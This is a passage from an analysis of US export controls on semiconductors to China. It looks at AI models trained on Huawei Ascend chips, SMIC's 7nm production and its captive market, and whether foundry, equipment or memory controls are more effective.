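|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 1.6 trillion | 1,000 Ascend 910Cs | post-training, by an outside team |
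| Xing4.1-Preview | China Telecom | 285 billion | 8,192 Ascend 910Cs | training |
| Spark-X2.6 | iFlytek | 293 billion | Chinese, type unnamed | training and inference |
| Next Qwen models | Alibaba | – | Alibaba's own | training, according to its chief executive |
| DeepSeek V5 | DeepSeek | – | Ascend 950 | training planned |

The DeepSeek-V4-Pro result attracted the most attention. James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, attributes the report of a 1,000-chip cluster to the Shenzhen government. The team's paper, *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), describes "full-parameter" post-training, which updates every weight in the model, whereas less compute-intensive methods adjust only a small set of added weights. Post-training was a real step beyond inference, but DeepSeek had already done the pre-training.

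China Telecom's model is better evidence. Radar Digital's *China Telecom trains 285B AI with Huawei chips* reports that the company used no Nvidia processors and that its researchers redesigned the model's architecture to suit the Ascend. The 8,192-processor cluster was large enough for serious work, although the model has less than a fifth as many parameters as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Only training the same model on Nvidia hardware would show how much the redesign reduced quality or added time.

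iFlytek makes a broader claim. Its chairman, Liu Qingfeng, said in October that Spark-X2.6 had overcome an efficiency bottleneck in training on Chinese chips for long tasks, according to Global Times' *Chinese tech company unveils new AI model* (2026). Liu also said that the model did better in real use than its public benchmark scores suggested, which is a convenient thing for a developer to say and a hard one to check.

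None of this shows that SMIC has replaced TSMC in AI training. Both documented cases used the 910C, and every 910C sample that outsiders opened contained TSMC dies. The results are good evidence about Huawei's design, networking and software, but they may have depended on dies that the export rules were meant to keep from Huawei.

DeepSeek's next model should be a cleaner test, because the Ascend 950 will depend much more on SMIC. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) cites a Chinese newspaper's report that DeepSeek had used the Ascend mainly for inference until then. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, dates the switch to full training to 2027. *DeepSeek工程師參與華為晶片設計 訓練環節徹底「去輝達化」*, from Taiwan's 聯合新聞網, reports that DeepSeek hoped to begin pre-training on the Ascend 950DT by the end of 2026 and was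 still testing the chip. It adds that Huawei would reserve most of its output of the next chip, the 960DT, for DeepSeek. If so, other Chinese laboratories may find it hard to follow DeepSeek's example.

*DeepSeek ajuda Huawei a desenhar chips* (Exame, 2026) cites a report by The Information that Huawei engineers are working in DeepSeek's offices to fit future chips to DeepSeek's models. DeepSeek has also published software that ports calculations and communication between processors to the Ascend 950. Exame cautions that some of DeepSeek's results came from an experimental setup that engineers had tuned by hand, and that tests of single components don't establish how fast a whole model would train.

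### The delays blamed on Chinese chips

Only one delay has a specific explanation of this kind. Patel and colleagues reported in September 2025 that using Huawei chips had delayed DeepSeek's next model, and that DeepSeek's models still produced most of their text on Western hardware. They also argued that without export controls, China would have had enough computing power for DeepSeek's R2 and V4 to be out already. V4 existed by early June 2026, so if they were right, the controls delayed it by up to about nine months after their article, plus however long it was already overdue.

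That claim combines two problems, a shortage of chips and chips that are unfamiliar or unreliable. Either can slow a project on its own. Denying foundry access contributes to both, but so do Nvidia's lead in software and the controls on memory. DeepSeek also has its own reasons to take longer over a model, and because it never announced a release date, it is unclear when any delay began.

Chinese industry figures agree that there is a shortage but disagree about how long it will last. In *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*, an AFP report carried by The Straits Times in November 2026, the Shanghai venture capitalist Bob Chen called the new rules and American efforts to stop Chinese firms from copying models' output a "total lockdown" in the short term. Zhang Yi, founder of the research firm iiMedia, expected acute pressure on model training and data-centre construction.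 Jia Zijian, who runs an education technology company, saw little effect on firms that build applications, since few of them train models and those that do can manage without the best chips. The report describes Chinese laboratories as slowly catching up with their American rivals, though until recently they mostly trained on Nvidia chips.

### Did the controls fail only where enforcement did?

Patel and colleagues concluded in 2025 that the export controls had been effective in limiting Chinese chip production, and they blamed the failures on gaps in how governments applied the rules. Huawei got TSMC dies because screening was poor. Samsung rushed HBM to China before the memory rule took effect. Japan and the Netherlands matched American equipment controls up to six months late or not at all, and Chinese factories stocked up in the meantime. In Congress, Moolenaar and Warren have pressed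 BIS for stricter enforcement.

The record mostly supports them on foundry access, since the later transistor limit would have exposed the die Sophgo ordered. But their forecast that output would fall in 2026 was wrong. Huawei avoided part of the memory limit by designing a processor that needs less bandwidth. This was legal, and no inspector could have stopped it.

CSIS traced the problem with SMIC to the wording of BIS's rule. Under the December 2020 listing, licensing officers were to refuse equipment "uniquely required" for chips at 10nm and below. Almost no machine qualifies, because the same equipment also makes older chips. Industry sources put the overlap between neighbouring generations above 90% in some cases. Suppliers stated this in their applications and officers approved them, granting 188 licences worth nearly $42 billion for SMIC between November 2020 and April 2021. The rule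 also did not cover machines that American firms built in places such as Singapore and Malaysia. SMIC could legally buy everything it needed for 7nm, so stricter enforcement of the same rule would have changed little.

Chinese state media called the 2023 Mate60 Pro proof that American pressure had failed. CSIS replied that the controls can still be useful even if progress despite them shows that they have not achieved all their aims. CSIS is right, but its argument does not establish how large the effect was. Anyone who blames every shortfall on enforcement also has to explain how much enforcement could realistically improve, since it depends on companies and governments in South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands that have their own interests.

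### Did the ban hand SMIC a captive market?

A common criticism is that the ban, though it slowed China down, also funded the Chinese industry's recovery. Tom's Hardware describes SMIC's position as captive, since its customers have no other source of advanced chips. Co-chief executive Zhao Haijun has used that position to negotiate what he calls "fairer pricing". SMIC's customers are growing too. Cambricon's revenue rose 108% in the first half of 2026 to 6 billion yuan, and its profit was 2.3 billion. In a June survey by Bloomberg Intelligence, 60 Chinese technology executives expected to spend 46% of their AI processor budgets on local chips over the following year, up from 30%.

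In an unsigned commentary, Global Times claims that years of controls sped up the growth of an industry that can manage without American technology. It argues that sales pay for research, which improves the chips. SMIC spent $258.4 million on research and development in the third quarter of 2026, about 8% of its revenue.

SMIC is earning more, but so far the link to better AI chips is weak. Zhao said the surge in demand came mostly from parts other than AI processors, and SMIC is raising prices mostly on wafers made with older processes. Part of its second-quarter profit came from a one-off gain at a subsidiary. The Financial Times' sources still put SMIC's 7nm yield below a third after five years of production, and SMIC cannot buy an EUV machine however much it earns.

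SMIC's captive market for AI chips depended on restricting both Chinese designers' access to TSMC and Nvidia's sales to China. If TSMC had cut off Huawei while Nvidia sold freely, most Chinese buyers would have kept buying Nvidia processors, and SMIC would have received few orders from AI chip designers. If Washington had restricted Nvidia but left TSMC open, Huawei and Cambricon would have won the same sales with dies made in Taiwan. Beijing added to the effect of the Nvidia restrictions by blocking H200 imports to protect Chinese suppliers.

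This criticism will be stronger if the shift lasts. Zhang Yi predicts that it will become irreversible once Chinese hardware and software work well together, and Chen says the restrictions made everyone more determined to switch. Tencent and Alibaba executives told investors in November that Chinese laboratories would increasingly have to rely on domestic chips. Buyers who have rewritten their software for the Ascend may not go back to Nvidia even if Washington lets them.

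### Would China have done this anyway?

China's drive for its own chips began well before the ban. CSIS notes the government set up its "Big Fund" for semiconductors in 2014 and made chips a priority of the Made in China 2025 plan a year later. SMIC was working on N+2 by early 2020, before BIS wrote the May rule. The memory maker YMTC had more than 800 people working full-time from about 2019 to remove American suppliers from its production. Patel and colleagues, who favour tighter controls, believe Beijing wants control of every layer of AI technology and will never willingly depend on foreigners.

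If so, relaxing the foundry rules would not have persuaded China to stop subsidising SMIC. But in CSIS's account, self-sufficiency was an industrial policy until 2018 and became a national security priority after the United States cut off the telecoms company ZTE and then added Huawei to the Entity List. American controls thus raised the status of an effort that had already begun. CSIS puts total state support above $100 billion.

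Government plans also did not decide where designers placed their orders. Huawei used TSMC for its best chips until TSMC had to refuse. Biren did the same in 2022, and Xiaomi was still using TSMC in 2026, five years after SMIC began offering a 7nm-class process. Soha names Baidu's chip unit and ByteDance as Samsung customers. Almost every large Chinese designer with a choice appears to have gone abroad for its most advanced chips. SMIC would have developed 7nm even if there had been no ban, but without HiSilicon as a customer.

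### Do equipment and memory controls matter more?

Industry experts told CSIS in 2023 that Chinese companies together could not supply even 10% of the types of advanced equipment that a 7nm factory needs. On this view, China's real dependence is on foreign equipment, and a ban on using TSMC only moves orders to a Chinese factory equipped with American, Japanese and Dutch tools. Patel and colleagues make a similar argument about memory, saying that China would have no AI processor industry of its own without foreign HBM. They also point out that Beijing's request in the 2025 trade talks concerned HBM and did not include TSMC.

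Beijing's request is weaker evidence than it looks. In 2025, unlisted Chinese designers could still order smaller chips from TSMC, and Patel and colleagues themselves believed that Huawei was still getting some chips there. Beijing had little reason to bargain for access its companies already had. The November 2026 rule closed the legal route, so Beijing's next list of requests will be better evidence.

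The case for equipment controls is stronger, but it doesn't make the foundry rules redundant. If TSMC still took Chinese designers' orders, they wouldn't need a Chinese 7nm factory, and controls on SMIC's equipment wouldn't affect their chips. Equipment controls keep SMIC behind, and this limits Huawei because it can't use TSMC. Access to TSMC could also have solved part of the problem of getting high-bandwidth memory (HBM), because the HBM rule exempted memory that a foundry had already packaged with a processor.

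Cutting off foundry access works faster than restricting equipment, but its effect fades as SMIC improves. TSMC can end a customer's supply within months, as it did with Huawei in 2020. Equipment controls take years to work, because factories keep the machines they have and stock up before each new rule. CXMT, which BIS had still not listed in September 2025, had stockpiled years' worth of equipment by then, according to Patel and colleagues. They expected it to add HBM lines eventually, and thought well-aimed sanctions could slow this considerably. Over the next few years, those lines are likely to matter more than anything TSMC does for Huawei's supply of HBM, which limits the processors best suited to training.
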